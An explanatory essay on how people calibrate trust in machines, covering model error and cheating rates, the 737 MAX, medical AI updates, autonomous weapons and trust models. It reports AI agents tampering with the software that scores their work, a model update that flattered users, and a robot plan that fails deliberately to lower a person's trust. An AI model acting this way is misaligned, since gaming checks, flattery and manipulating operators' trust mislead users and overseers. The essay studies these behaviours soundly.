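People who use language models often switch between products, which is a larger change than an update. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know, as a share of the factual questions they fail to answer correctly. In October 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)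 put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

Users mostly want to know how likely a model is to be right when it gives an answer. The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the published figures are enough to estimate this roughly for three of the models.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Chance that a given answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
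| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right of the three models, but when it gives an answer, that answer is the least likely to be right. Someone who had learned from Argon that an answer is almost always right would overestimate the reliability of Opus's answers by about 17 percentage points on questions like these. Someone switching from Opus to Argon would waste time on unnecessary checks. The gap may be smaller on everyday questions, which all three models can answer correctly more often.

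The change from Argon to Carbon also shows a limitation of the compatibility score. Carbon is more accurate than Argon but gives more than twice as many wrong answers, and some of these may be to questions that Argon declined to answer. Those errors don't lower the score, because Argon didn't answer the questions correctly either. They can still mislead a user who has learned that the model declines questions it can't answer correctly.

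An update can also make a model worse at one kind of work while improving it overall. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the firm's general index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. Programmers may find omissions harder to spot than errors because what the answer does include can all be correct.

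Models also differ in how often they cheat. The security firm Gray Swan tests AI agents for cheating, such as tampering with the software that scores their work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In 50 such runs, a user would expect about 4 cases of cheating from Neon and 31 from Flash. The maker's name is therefore a poor guide to how closely users need to watch an agent.

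These rates are imprecise and apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, so models may cheat less in ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.1%, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, so a user who learned caution from that model might now trust its successor too little. A good record on cheating also doesn't carry over to other dangers. Google's newest models were among the strongest when Gray Swan tested whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

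Users have little time to learn any of this. Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 3 September and its results for GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks later. Its reports on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and Gemini 4 Carbon came four weeks apart, and Gray Swan dates its five newest model reports between 10 and 18 November. An operator who checks one answer a day needs about six weeks to notice a fall in reliability from 95% to 85%, and by then the model may no longer be in use.

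An update can change a machine's behavior without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that its tests before release had looked good and that people who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. Users' approval had, if anything, risen while the advice got worse, so a developer who judged updates by whether users still trusted the model would have released this one.

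### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines have long used *differences training* to prepare pilots qualified on one version of an aircraft to fly another. It covers only what has changed between the two versions. US regulators grade it from level A, which pilots can complete by reading, to level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. It saves a great deal of time, and it is safe if the list of differences is complete and the training is thorough enough for each of them.

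Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots of the previous 737 qualified for the MAX through level B training, a short computer course with no simulator session. Neither the course nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS.

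On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

Some of what pilots had learned on older 737s was no longer true. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose further down. MCAS bypassed that safeguard. Pilots had also practised for a *runaway stabiliser*, but as a continuous movement. MCAS stopped when the pilot pressed the trim switch, then started again about five seconds after the pilot let go. Switching off the stabiliser's motor would have stopped it, but the Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times without doing so.

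In the terms used for AI updates, the 737 MAX was an incompatible version. Its pilots expected it to behave like the 737 they knew, and on most flights it did. Most had never heard of MCAS, so they had not come to overtrust it. This reading is an inference from what the crews did, because nobody measured their trust.

Boeing also relied on old habits carrying over. In its safety analysis, it assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation within seconds and respond as they would to any runaway stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested this assumption in simulators without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. On both flights, crews had to deal with a shaking control column and disagreeing instruments at the same time.

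Carried-over trust was only one of several causes. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, including a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and incomplete maintenance records. On the aircraft's previous flight, the crew had the same fault, but with a third pilot in the cockpit they switched off the motor and landed safely. Their report left the next crew with incomplete information about the problem. Engineers had also let a single sensor control a powerful system. Money influenced the decisions about training. A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

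The Ethiopian crash also shows that telling people about a change may not be enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand, and they apparently switched the motor back on. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training and changes to MCAS, which now compares two sensors and acts only once per event.

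Differences training has no easy equivalent for AI models. Boeing's engineers knew they had added MCAS and could have put it on the list of differences. Developers who retrain a neural network have no such list, because training may alter its behaviour on millions of possible inputs. They can compare the two versions on test cases, as Bansal and colleagues did, and look for the kinds of cases where the new one does worse.

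### Planned changes to medical AI

American regulators judge an update to a medical device mainly by whether the device remains safe and effective. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has also let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new review for each one.

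The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should describe each intended change, set out a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data for retraining, the results a new version must achieve, and how the manufacturer will release it and inform users. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. For example, a company might use a plan to retrain a scan reader on images from new scanners, but not to make it detect another disease.

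Such a plan limits how far a device's reliability can fall, which helps keep users' trust correct. Their knowledge of where the device fails may still go out of date, depending on which tests the plan requires. A rule that overall accuracy must not fall would have allowed the version that cut the team's score from 98 to 90. Separate tests for elderly patients would have revealed the problem in Bansal's hospital example, if someone had thought to include them. A manufacturer could also set a minimum compatibility score, or test new versions with doctors who are used to the old one.

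Notices to users are a weaker protection. The FDA's guidance recommends telling users that a device has such a plan and how updates change its performance. A doctor who reads that sensitivity has risen from 90% to 93% learns how much the device has improved, but not for which patients it is more likely to be wrong.

### Machines that learn in use

A machine that learns as it works may have no specific date on which it changed, unlike one updated through released versions. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers cannot develop suitable trust in highly autonomous weapons under current methods of buying them and training people to use them. Their argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of trust.

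The talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* describes *thin trust* as knowing what something will do. It comes from predictable, reliable behaviour and works only in familiar contexts. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck. *Thick trust* means knowing why someone acts as they do. Soldiers need thick trust in each other because battle produces situations that no training could have included, and if they know a comrade's values and aims, they can still predict what the comrade will do.

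An autonomous weapon can behave in new ways even in a familiar context, which rules out thin trust. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so soldiers can't easily form thick trust. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. They distinguish autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning, and the problem arises even for a weapon that never learns. Learning makes it worse, because the weapon's behavior and the reasons for it may change after the soldier has come to know them.

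This is doubtful as a prediction about how soldiers will feel, because the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a system they did not understand, and trusted it too much. The argument is stronger if it is about what trust would be justified. Even then, it leaves out a useful middle case between thin and thick trust, which is trust based on what Lee and See call a machine's process. An operator who knows how a machine works can judge whether it suits some new contexts without attributing values to it, although such knowledge is hard to get for a large neural network.

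Developers can also restrict what a machine may learn after release. The strictest limit is to freeze the machine, collect data in the field, and retrain and retest it before releasing a new version. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires new testing when learning changes how a weapon operates. Freezing a machine means that it again changes on a definite date, but it can't adapt during a mission.

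A looser limit lets the machine learn within fixed bounds. For example, an insulin pump could adapt to its patient but always stay within 20% of the dose a doctor has set. The patient can't predict the exact dose but can rely on the range, and so can have thin trust in the pump as long as the limit holds. Adaptation therefore doesn't always undermine trust, and Roff and Danks's argument applies best to machines that learn without such bounds.

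Users who trust a machine only up to its guaranteed accuracy may rely on it too little. Suppose a learning system is guaranteed to be at least 85% accurate and is actually 97% accurate, while its operator alone is right 90% of the time. An operator who relies only on the guarantee will do the work by hand and make 20 errors in 200 decisions, where the machine would have made 6.

A limit on overall accuracy can also fail to protect the operator's knowledge of where the machine fails. In the earlier example, the machine is right on 80 of 100 cases and the user overrides it on the other 20. If each small adjustment fixes one of the original failures and creates a new one, accuracy stays at 80%, and each version keeps 79 of the 80 cases that the previous version got right, a compatibility score of almost 99%. After 20 adjustments, all of the machine's failures are new. A user who still overrides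 the same 20 cases gets 18 of them right, along with 60 of the 80 they accept. The team's score has fallen from 98 to 78, below the 80 that the machine would score alone.

No single step in that sequence would have alarmed a tester who compared each version only with the one before. But the final version still gets right only 60 of the 80 cases, or 75%, that the version the user had learned got right. Developers who want to protect users' trust therefore need to compare a learning machine with the version its users know, which may differ between users.

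Roff and Danks also suggest giving each weapon a specialist handler like those who work with military dogs, training the weapon with its whole unit, and reforming development and purchasing so that everyone involved understands the system. A handler who works with one machine every day is more likely to notice gradual changes than someone who works with it only on missions. But if each machine learns from its own surroundings, two initially identical machines will come to behave differently, and what a handler knows about one will become less useful for the other.

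## When a new person takes over

When an experienced operator leaves, the machine's logs, fault reports and test results remain. The replacement can read all of them but has never watched the machine fail in fog or learned from experience which of its alarms are usually false. They still have to decide on their first day how far to rely on the machine.

McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, review the main accounts of where a newcomer's initial trust in a machine comes from. This trust depends on the person's past experience with machines and general tendency to trust or distrust them, as well as on training, workplace norms and the attitudes of existing team members.

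It is unclear how much a newcomer's background matters. McGrath and colleagues cite two reviews that pooled earlier studies and reached different answers. Hancock and colleagues (2011) found that trust in robots depended mainly on the robot, with little influence from the person or the surroundings. Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found that trust in AI also depended strongly on the user's expertise, culture and gender. The results may differ because people rely more on their own assumptions when they can't see what a system is doing, but the reviews also covered different studies from different decades.

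### How one person's trust changes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust with two running totals, *a* for good experience and *b* for bad:

trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Each success by the machine adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. This is the Beta–Binomial method of counting imagined and real outcomes, except that successes and failures can have different weights. These weights and the starting totals differ from person to person.

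Suppose each success adds 1 to a person's success total and each failure adds 2 to their failure total. A veteran has totals of 40 and 4, and a newcomer has 4 and 1. Both then see the machine fail once.

| | Veteran | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Trust after the failure | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Successes needed to restore it | 20 | 8 |

The newcomer's trust falls by 23 points and the veteran's by 4. Much of this difference is reasonable, because someone with little evidence should adjust their trust more after each new observation. If failures counted the same as successes, the newcomer's trust would still fall by 13 points, to 0.67. The other 10 points come from giving failures double weight.

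The newcomer also needs fewer successes to regain trust in the machine, but may switch it off and never see them. If both people are right 70% of the time when working alone, the newcomer now has a reason to do that, while the veteran doesn't.

With long experience, the starting totals stop mattering and trust settles at a fixed level. For a machine with reliability *r*,

final trust = *r* × success weight ÷ (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

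If a machine is right 90% of the time and a person weights failures twice as heavily as successes, their trust settles at 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.20), or about 0.82. If we read trust as an expected success rate, this person will undertrust the machine by about 8 points, however long they work with it. Someone who weights both outcomes equally will settle at 0.90, so two colleagues can watch the same machine for years and still trust it to different degrees.

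Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with simulated drones. The drones looked for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The researchers treated each person in turn as the newcomer and the other 38 as predecessors. The model started with weights typical of the predecessors, then adjusted them using the newcomer's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model adapted from Lee and Moray's work on the pasteurisation plant and 0.139 for another model. Guo and Yang had simplified both comparison models to use only the machine's record, so neither was tested in its full form.

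The model also assumes that the machine's reliability stays constant, so it suits a change of operator better than a change of machine. It predicts how much a person will trust the machine, but not whether that trust is correct.

### Three patterns of trust

Some people's trust doesn't follow the machine's record. In Guo and Yang's data, four people reported almost no trust throughout, and others changed their ratings sharply from trial to trial. They sorted participants into three types: *Bayesian decision makers*, whose trust changes as the model predicts; *disbelievers*, whose trust stays low; and *oscillators*, whose trust swings widely.

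*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three patterns among 45 people. Participants searched 100 simulated houses for threats. At each house, a drone advised them either to go straight in or to send an armoured robot first, which was safer but slower. They rated their trust after every house.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, repeated the exercise with 130 people and a threat detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Participants also had to keep a drifting circle on a target. They could see only one task at a time, so checking the detector's answer left less time to track the circle.

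| | Bayesian | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the images themselves | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Threat detection score (out of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |
| Circle score (out of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |

The disbelievers' extra checking didn't significantly improve their detection, and it lost them about 130 points on the circle compared with the Bayesian group. The detector was poor, so some distrust was justified. A disbeliever who took over a much better machine could lose more points.

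The weights that Chung and Yang fitted to each group give a rough idea of how much more. On average, a success added 2.21 and a failure 1.88 for the Bayesian group, compared with 0.43 and 6.48 for disbelievers. Under the formula for final trust, these averages mean that with a machine that is right 95% of the time, the Bayesian group would settle at about 0.96 and disbelievers at about 0.56. Nobody has tested whether people keep the same weights with a better machine.

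The same figures suggest that first impressions can last. The Bayesian group's starting totals added up to about 360 on average, and 100 trials with a detector that was right 66% of the time would add only about 210. Even after the whole experiment, their starting totals still outweighed their experience with the detector. With totals that large, one failure lowers trust by less than half a percentage point. The newcomer whose trust fell from 0.80 to 0.57 is therefore an extreme case compared with most of these participants, and for many newcomers a bigger danger may be adjusting too slowly.

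An employer might want to know a newcomer's type in advance. Chung and Yang built a predictor from seven personal traits, and it was right 70% of the time. Calling everyone Bayesian would also have been right for 70% of the sample (91 of 130). Unlike that rule, the predictor identified some disbelievers and oscillators, but the researchers tested it on only about 26 people.

The traits that distinguished disbelievers varied between studies. Bhat and colleagues found disbelievers less extraverted, with some sign that they were less agreeable, but agreeableness made no difference in the larger study. In both studies, disbelievers had low expectations of automation. A few practice trials may be more informative than a personality test. When Guo and Yang cut the number of initial ratings from 40 to 5, their model's typical error rose only from 0.068 to 0.076.

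### How trust passes between colleagues

In the model so far, the newcomer learns only by watching the machine. In *Enabling Team of Teams*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) extended it to teams of several people and robots by adding what people learn from each other. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes the extended version, called the trust inference and propagation (TIP) model, as the first mathematical framework for such teams.

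When the newcomer sees the machine at work, TIP updates *a* and *b* as before. When the newcomer hears what a colleague thinks of the machine, the update depends on the gap between the newcomer's trust in the machine, *t*, and the colleague's trust in it, *u*, and on the newcomer's trust in the colleague, *c*. All three range from 0 to 1.

If *u* is higher than *t*, *a* rises by *S* × *c* × (*u* − *t*)

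If *u* is lower than *t*, *b* rises by *F* × *c* × (*t* − *u*)

*S* and *F* are personal weights for good and bad reports. Suppose both are 5, and the newcomer with totals of 4 and 1 hears from a colleague whose trust in the machine is 0.30. If the newcomer trusts the colleague at 0.9, *b* rises by 2.25 and the newcomer's trust in the machine falls from 0.80 to 0.55, about as far as if the newcomer had seen the machine fail. If the newcomer trusts the colleague at 0.2, trust in the machine falls to 0.73. The same report from a colleague trusted at 0.9 would lower the trust of the veteran with totals of 40 and 4 only from 0.91 to 0.86.

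The researchers tested TIP by having 15 pairs of people search for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. *TIP*, the journal version of the work, reports that the model matched people's trust ratings significantly better than a baseline model. The comparison measured how well each model could be fitted to ratings already collected. A model with extra weights to adjust should do at least as well on such a test as one without them, so accurate predictions of new pairs' ratings would be stronger evidence.

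TIP's update also ignores how much experience lies behind a colleague's trust, so a trust of 0.91 counts the same after one shift as after ten years. It counts repeated reports, so a newcomer who hears the same opinion every morning but never sees the machine working will drift towards the colleague's view without any new evidence. The model also assumes that colleagues report their trust honestly.

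Other studies support the idea that trust in a machine spreads between teammates. In two studies, *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) found that a teammate's trust in an AI strongly predicted a person's own trust in it. The relationship disappeared when the person considered the teammate less trustworthy, as TIP would predict for a low value of *c*. One of the studies was observational, so teammates might have agreed partly because they had seen the same AI behaviour. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) tested 64 people in pairs of friends or strangers and found that trust in drones spread in both kinds of pair.

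In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. They found that opinions about the AI spread more readily when the person or AI expressing them seemed trustworthy.

In a laboratory experiment by Duan and colleagues, pairs of teams worked together on a simulated reconnaissance flight, with two people and an AI in each team. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. Within a team, people formed their views by dealing with the AI directly, while word of mouth mattered more between teams. The experiment had 40 participants, who made up only ten pairs of teams. If the result holds, a new operator is more likely to pick up a predecessor's distrust of a machine than their trust in it.

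Working with others can also lead people to rate an unreliable robot more favorably. *On the effect of augmented-reality multi-user interfaces and shared mental models* (2024) compared 37 people's ratings of a four-legged robot. People who shared an unreliable robot through a common display gave it ratings closer to those for a reliable robot than people who used it alone did. The researchers see this as a promising way to manage and calibrate trust. But the robot was still unreliable, so higher ratings could mean worse calibration unless the shared display helped people get better results from it.

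### When second-hand trust is better

It is tempting to treat trust based on hearsay as a poor substitute for experience. For a newcomer, it is often the better guide.

Suppose a machine is now right 90% of the time. A veteran has seen 1,000 of its decisions, but under slightly different conditions in which it was right 95% of the time, so the veteran's estimate is about 5 points too high. A newcomer who has checked ten decisions has an unbiased estimate, but with so few cases it will typically be off by about 9.5 points. The newcomer needs about 35 checked cases before their estimate becomes more accurate than the veteran's. If they learn the outcome of only one case in ten, they need to handle about 350.

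Hearsay has a larger advantage when failures are rare. For example, a machine might fail whenever two particular sensors ice up together, which happens once in 1,000 cases. An operator who handles one case each working day would wait four years on average to see this failure, and would have a 78% chance of not seeing it in the first year. A colleague could warn the newcomer by describing the failure in one sentence, but not by reporting only a trust level of 0.91.

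A colleague can pass on a false belief about a machine as easily as a true one. An update may have fixed the fault they warn about, or they may have blamed the machine for someone else's mistake. The newcomer is more likely to discover the error if the colleague overrated the machine. Someone wrongly told that it copes with ice will rely on it there and see it fail, provided they get feedback. If they are wrongly told that it can't cope, they will do those cases by hand, may never learn that it can, and may later repeat the warning to their own replacement.

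False distrust is therefore likely to last longer, and Duan's experiment suggests that distrust also spreads more easily. False trust can still be more dangerous, because the failure that corrects it may kill someone. The Patriot crews of 2003 had taken much of their confidence from the Army, and Konaev and colleagues report that investigators partly blamed uncritical trust in automation for the loss of the Tornado and the later loss of the F-18. A newcomer has good reason to act on a serious warning immediately and then to test, in conditions where a failure would do no harm, whether it is still true.

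First-hand impressions can be wrong too. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024), participants worked with two identical rovers that moved at about the same speed. Some were convinced afterwards that one rover was much slower, and one of these participants had regretted calling that rover for help. If they had briefed a successor, they would have passed on this mistaken belief.

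### Swift trust

Sometimes the whole team is new, so there is no colleague to ask. In 1996, Meyerson, Weick and Kramer introduced the idea of *swift trust* to explain how temporary groups can cooperate without first getting to know each other. Group members start by assuming that the others can be trusted, and revise that assumption if things go wrong.

Researchers have since applied the idea of swift trust to robots. Milivojevic and colleagues describe an account by Haring and colleagues in which swift trust has four sources: a person's tendency to trust, the surroundings, surface cues such as appearance, and *imported information*. Imported information includes certificates, stereotypes about a type of teammate, and the reputation of whoever supplied the robot.

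Milivojevic's team recruited 22 people in a converted department store in Bristol, including a firefighter and a police officer. All had limited or no experience with robots. Each searched a mock building for gas leaks with the two rovers, calling one over whenever a damaged pipe needed a joint inspection. For half the participants, the rovers stopped responding for three minutes.

Afterwards, trust was significantly lower in the group with the interruption than in the group without it. People in the interrupted group sent the rovers about 35 messages, compared with about 12 in the other group. Some said their trust partly recovered when the rovers responded again, and one estimated it at about half its earlier level.

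In interviews, participants gave the kinds of reasons that the theory predicts. One dismissed the rovers as toys because of how they looked. Another assumed that the university would not have used them if it thought they might fail. That was a sensible inference, since an institution's decision to use a machine is usually some evidence that it works. But the inference depends on what the institution is using the machine for, and here the university had planned the failure.

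Participants disagreed about whether a robot can have integrity, which the researchers count as one of three parts of trust, alongside capability and predictability. Around a quarter called it the most important part, while many doubted that it applied to robots. When the rovers stopped answering, some people suspected a lost signal and others found them rude or selfish. One participant suspected the signal at first but, after three or four failed calls, began to wonder whether the rover was being rude or selfish. Someone who blames the signal will expect the rover to work once the link is restored, but someone who thinks it was being selfish may expect it to refuse again.

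Swift trust may also be less well founded for machines than for people. A firefighter's qualification is evidence of skills they can adapt to an unfamiliar building, whereas a robot's certificate covers the conditions it was tested in, and its makers may not know how it will behave in others. People who join a temporary team also usually care about their reputations, which gives them a reason to do their best for strangers. A newcomer who initially trusts a robot as they would a person is relying on its makers and on whoever chose to deploy it.

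The experiment can't show whether the participants' initial level of trust was correct, because their swift trust was in an autonomous system that did not exist. Two people were secretly driving the rovers, and no participant reported suspecting it.

### Operators from different countries

A newcomer may also come from another country's armed forces. Konaev and colleagues warn that joint operations in coalitions such as NATO could suffer if commanders from some allied countries are more reluctant to use AI. They cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. But they also cite an earlier study of negative attitudes towards robots, in which Americans had the most positive views of any group.

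The two studies asked about different things, so neither is a good basis for ranking countries. A person who says they trust "AI" may be thinking of a translation app, a hiring system or an armed drone. Neither result shows which country's people trust too much, because that depends on the reliability of the systems they had in mind.

The larger survey also found that younger people trust AI more than older people. Konaev and colleagues point out that the difference could be due to age or generation. If it is generational, each new intake of operators will tend to be more trusting than the people they replace, but if it is due to age, operators may become more sceptical as they rise to command.

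In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (2018), Chien, Lewis and colleagues gave people in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey the same simulated task with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the participants' workload. These changes had broadly similar effects in all three countries, but the countries differed in how much people trusted the aid at the start and in how strong some of the effects were.

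In the Beta model, culture would then mostly change the starting totals and have less effect on how people learn. Differences between allies would be greatest when a coalition first forms and would shrink as its members gained experience with the same equipment. They might shrink slowly, given how much weight Chung and Yang's participants gave to their starting expectations.

Even when allies agree, they may all be wrong. Officers who all overtrust a machine will coordinate smoothly until it fails. Some disagreement may also be justified. The country that built a system can usually see more of its test record than the countries that borrow it, and an ally with less evidence has good reason to be more cautious.

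Nationality is also a crude way to predict how a particular officer will behave. Chung and Yang measured five cultural values, including collectivism and respect for hierarchy. Four of the five did not differ significantly between the three types of people, yet within that sample, typical trust in the same kind of detector was about 0.57 in the Bayesian group and 0.12 among disbelievers.

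## Systems designed around earlier operators

Designers have to make assumptions about who will use a machine. They choose displays that suited the people who tested them, fit models of trust to data from past users, and train some machines alongside particular partners. A new operator may differ from all of these people, so an unchanged machine may work less well for the new operator than it did for earlier ones.

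### Displays chosen by early users

Konaev and colleagues want developers to consult users closely about what a system should show them, but users don't all need the same thing. Research on whether a machine should display its uncertainty has given mixed results. In the experiments with the robotic mule, displaying uncertainty didn't increase participants' trust any further. In other research, it made machines seem more trustworthy and improved team performance. Konaev and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on the mission and the individual.

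Suppose the people who test a machine overtrust it by 10 percentage points, so its designers add a warning that lowers everyone's trust by 10 points. The testers are now calibrated, but a new operator who would have trusted the machine correctly without the warning will undertrust it by 10 points, and one who already undertrusted it by 10 will undertrust it by 20. If instead half the testers overtrust the machine by 10 points and half undertrust it by 10, their average trust is correct, and designers who look only at the average will miss both errors.

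### Four groups of drivers

Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Facial Expressions*, looked for groups of people who respond differently to the same automation. The Army Research Laboratory team recruited 24 people and analysed the 19 who had complete data. In a simulator on a moving platform, each person completed five drives of about 12 minutes, following a lead vehicle around a circuit. They drove once by hand and four times with automation they could use when they chose. The automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and was either reliable or unreliable.

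The researchers used a statistical method to sort participants by age, personality, response to uncertainty, and starting levels of trust, stress and workload, without defining the groups in advance. Four groups fitted the data best.

| Group | People | Main traits | Response to the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Oldest, extraverted, keen on change | Higher trust when it was reliable, little loss when it wasn't |
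| 2 | 6 | Average, but anxious about uncertainty | More stress with any automation, and a sharp loss of trust when full control was unreliable |
| 3 | 3 | Agreeable, low in conscientiousness | Less stress, and trust that mostly followed reliability |
| 4 | 4 | Youngest, most neurotic, prefer predictability | Loss of trust when it was unreliable |

Overall, trust rose with reliable automation and fell with unreliable automation. The size of the change differed by group on one trust questionnaire (p = 0.013), but the result was borderline on the other (p = 0.064).

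A webcam also recorded participants' faces, and software scored six expressions, such as anger and happiness. Group 1 showed the most happiness and contempt, and looked angrier and more fearful when driving by hand than when the automation was driving. Neubauer and colleagues take this as a sign of overtrust. But average expressions did not vary significantly with the type or reliability of the automation, so they seem to reflect differences between people more than whether someone had noticed that the automation was unreliable.

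The groups are very small, and nobody has shown that a new sample would divide in the same way. Sorting people by how their trust changed over time produced three patterns, so the number of groups may depend on what is used to sort them. Part of the difference between groups could also be an artefact, because the researchers used people's starting trust to form the groups and the results measure change from a starting level. People who happen to give unusually low ratings at first will tend to give higher ones later, whatever the automation does. The researchers also did not compare anyone's trust with the automation's actual success rate. They inferred which groups overtrusted or undertrusted it from questionnaires, expressions and driving errors.

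Konaev and colleagues cite this study to support their warning that trust built into a system may not hold for new team members. The study does suggest that one design will affect people differently, but it did not vary any display or explanation, or test a system designed for one group on another. Konaev and colleagues also describe the participants as soldiers, whereas the laboratory's report describes them only by their age range and their normal or corrected vision.

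The U.S. Army's *Personality-based approach may be key to partnering with robots* (2020) presents the groups as a practical compromise, because designers could tailor a system to a few types of people without modeling each person. Neubauer says that people prone to overtrust probably need prompts to take over, and that the same prompts might make people biased against automation respond even worse. If so, a system designed to calibrate the first group's trust would fail with new operators from the second, but the experiment did not test this.

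### Robots that estimate trust

Some machines estimate how much the current operator trusts them and choose their actions accordingly. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a system for a robot arm that helps a person clear a table. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object. The team's points depend on what happens:

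| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust directly, so the model treats it as a hidden state with seven levels and gives each level a probability. This kind of model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. In each cycle, the robot reaches for an object and the person either steps in or doesn't. If the person steps in, the model raises the probability that trust is low. The model then adjusts its estimate for the outcome, since a success usually raises trust and a failure lowers it, and the robot picks the next object based on the whole task. Chen and colleagues used data from 222 online participants to learn how people behave at each level of trust.

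They tested the system with a robot that never failed, and compared it with a robot that ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. The trust-estimating robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. Among 201 people online, it reduced the rate at which people stepped in by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. Among 20 people working with a real robot, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Teams with the trust-estimating robot also scored significantly more points in both experiments. A robot that always started with the bottles, without estimating anyone's trust, might have done as well, but neither experiment included one. The original data also gave only weak support for modelling trust. A model of people's choices that included trust fitted them only slightly better than one without it (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), and it had more adjustable parameters.

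Chen and colleagues then worked out what the robot should do if it dropped the glass 90% of the time and could also fail on purpose. For this version, they lowered the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. The best plan starts with the can, as a test. If the person steps in, the robot treats their trust as low and goes for the glass, because the model predicts they will step in again. If the person lets it take the can, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower their trust before it reaches for the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan designed to maximise trust. The simulated people all behaved as the model predicted, so these runs can't show how the plan would work with people unlike the original 222.

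A simplified version with only two levels of trust shows what could go wrong. Suppose high and low trust were equally common among past users. Those with high trust stopped the robot at the can 5% of the time, and those with low trust did so 60% of the time. Only people with high trust let the robot try to take the glass, which loses the team 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8). Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points and, we assume, always turns high trust into low.

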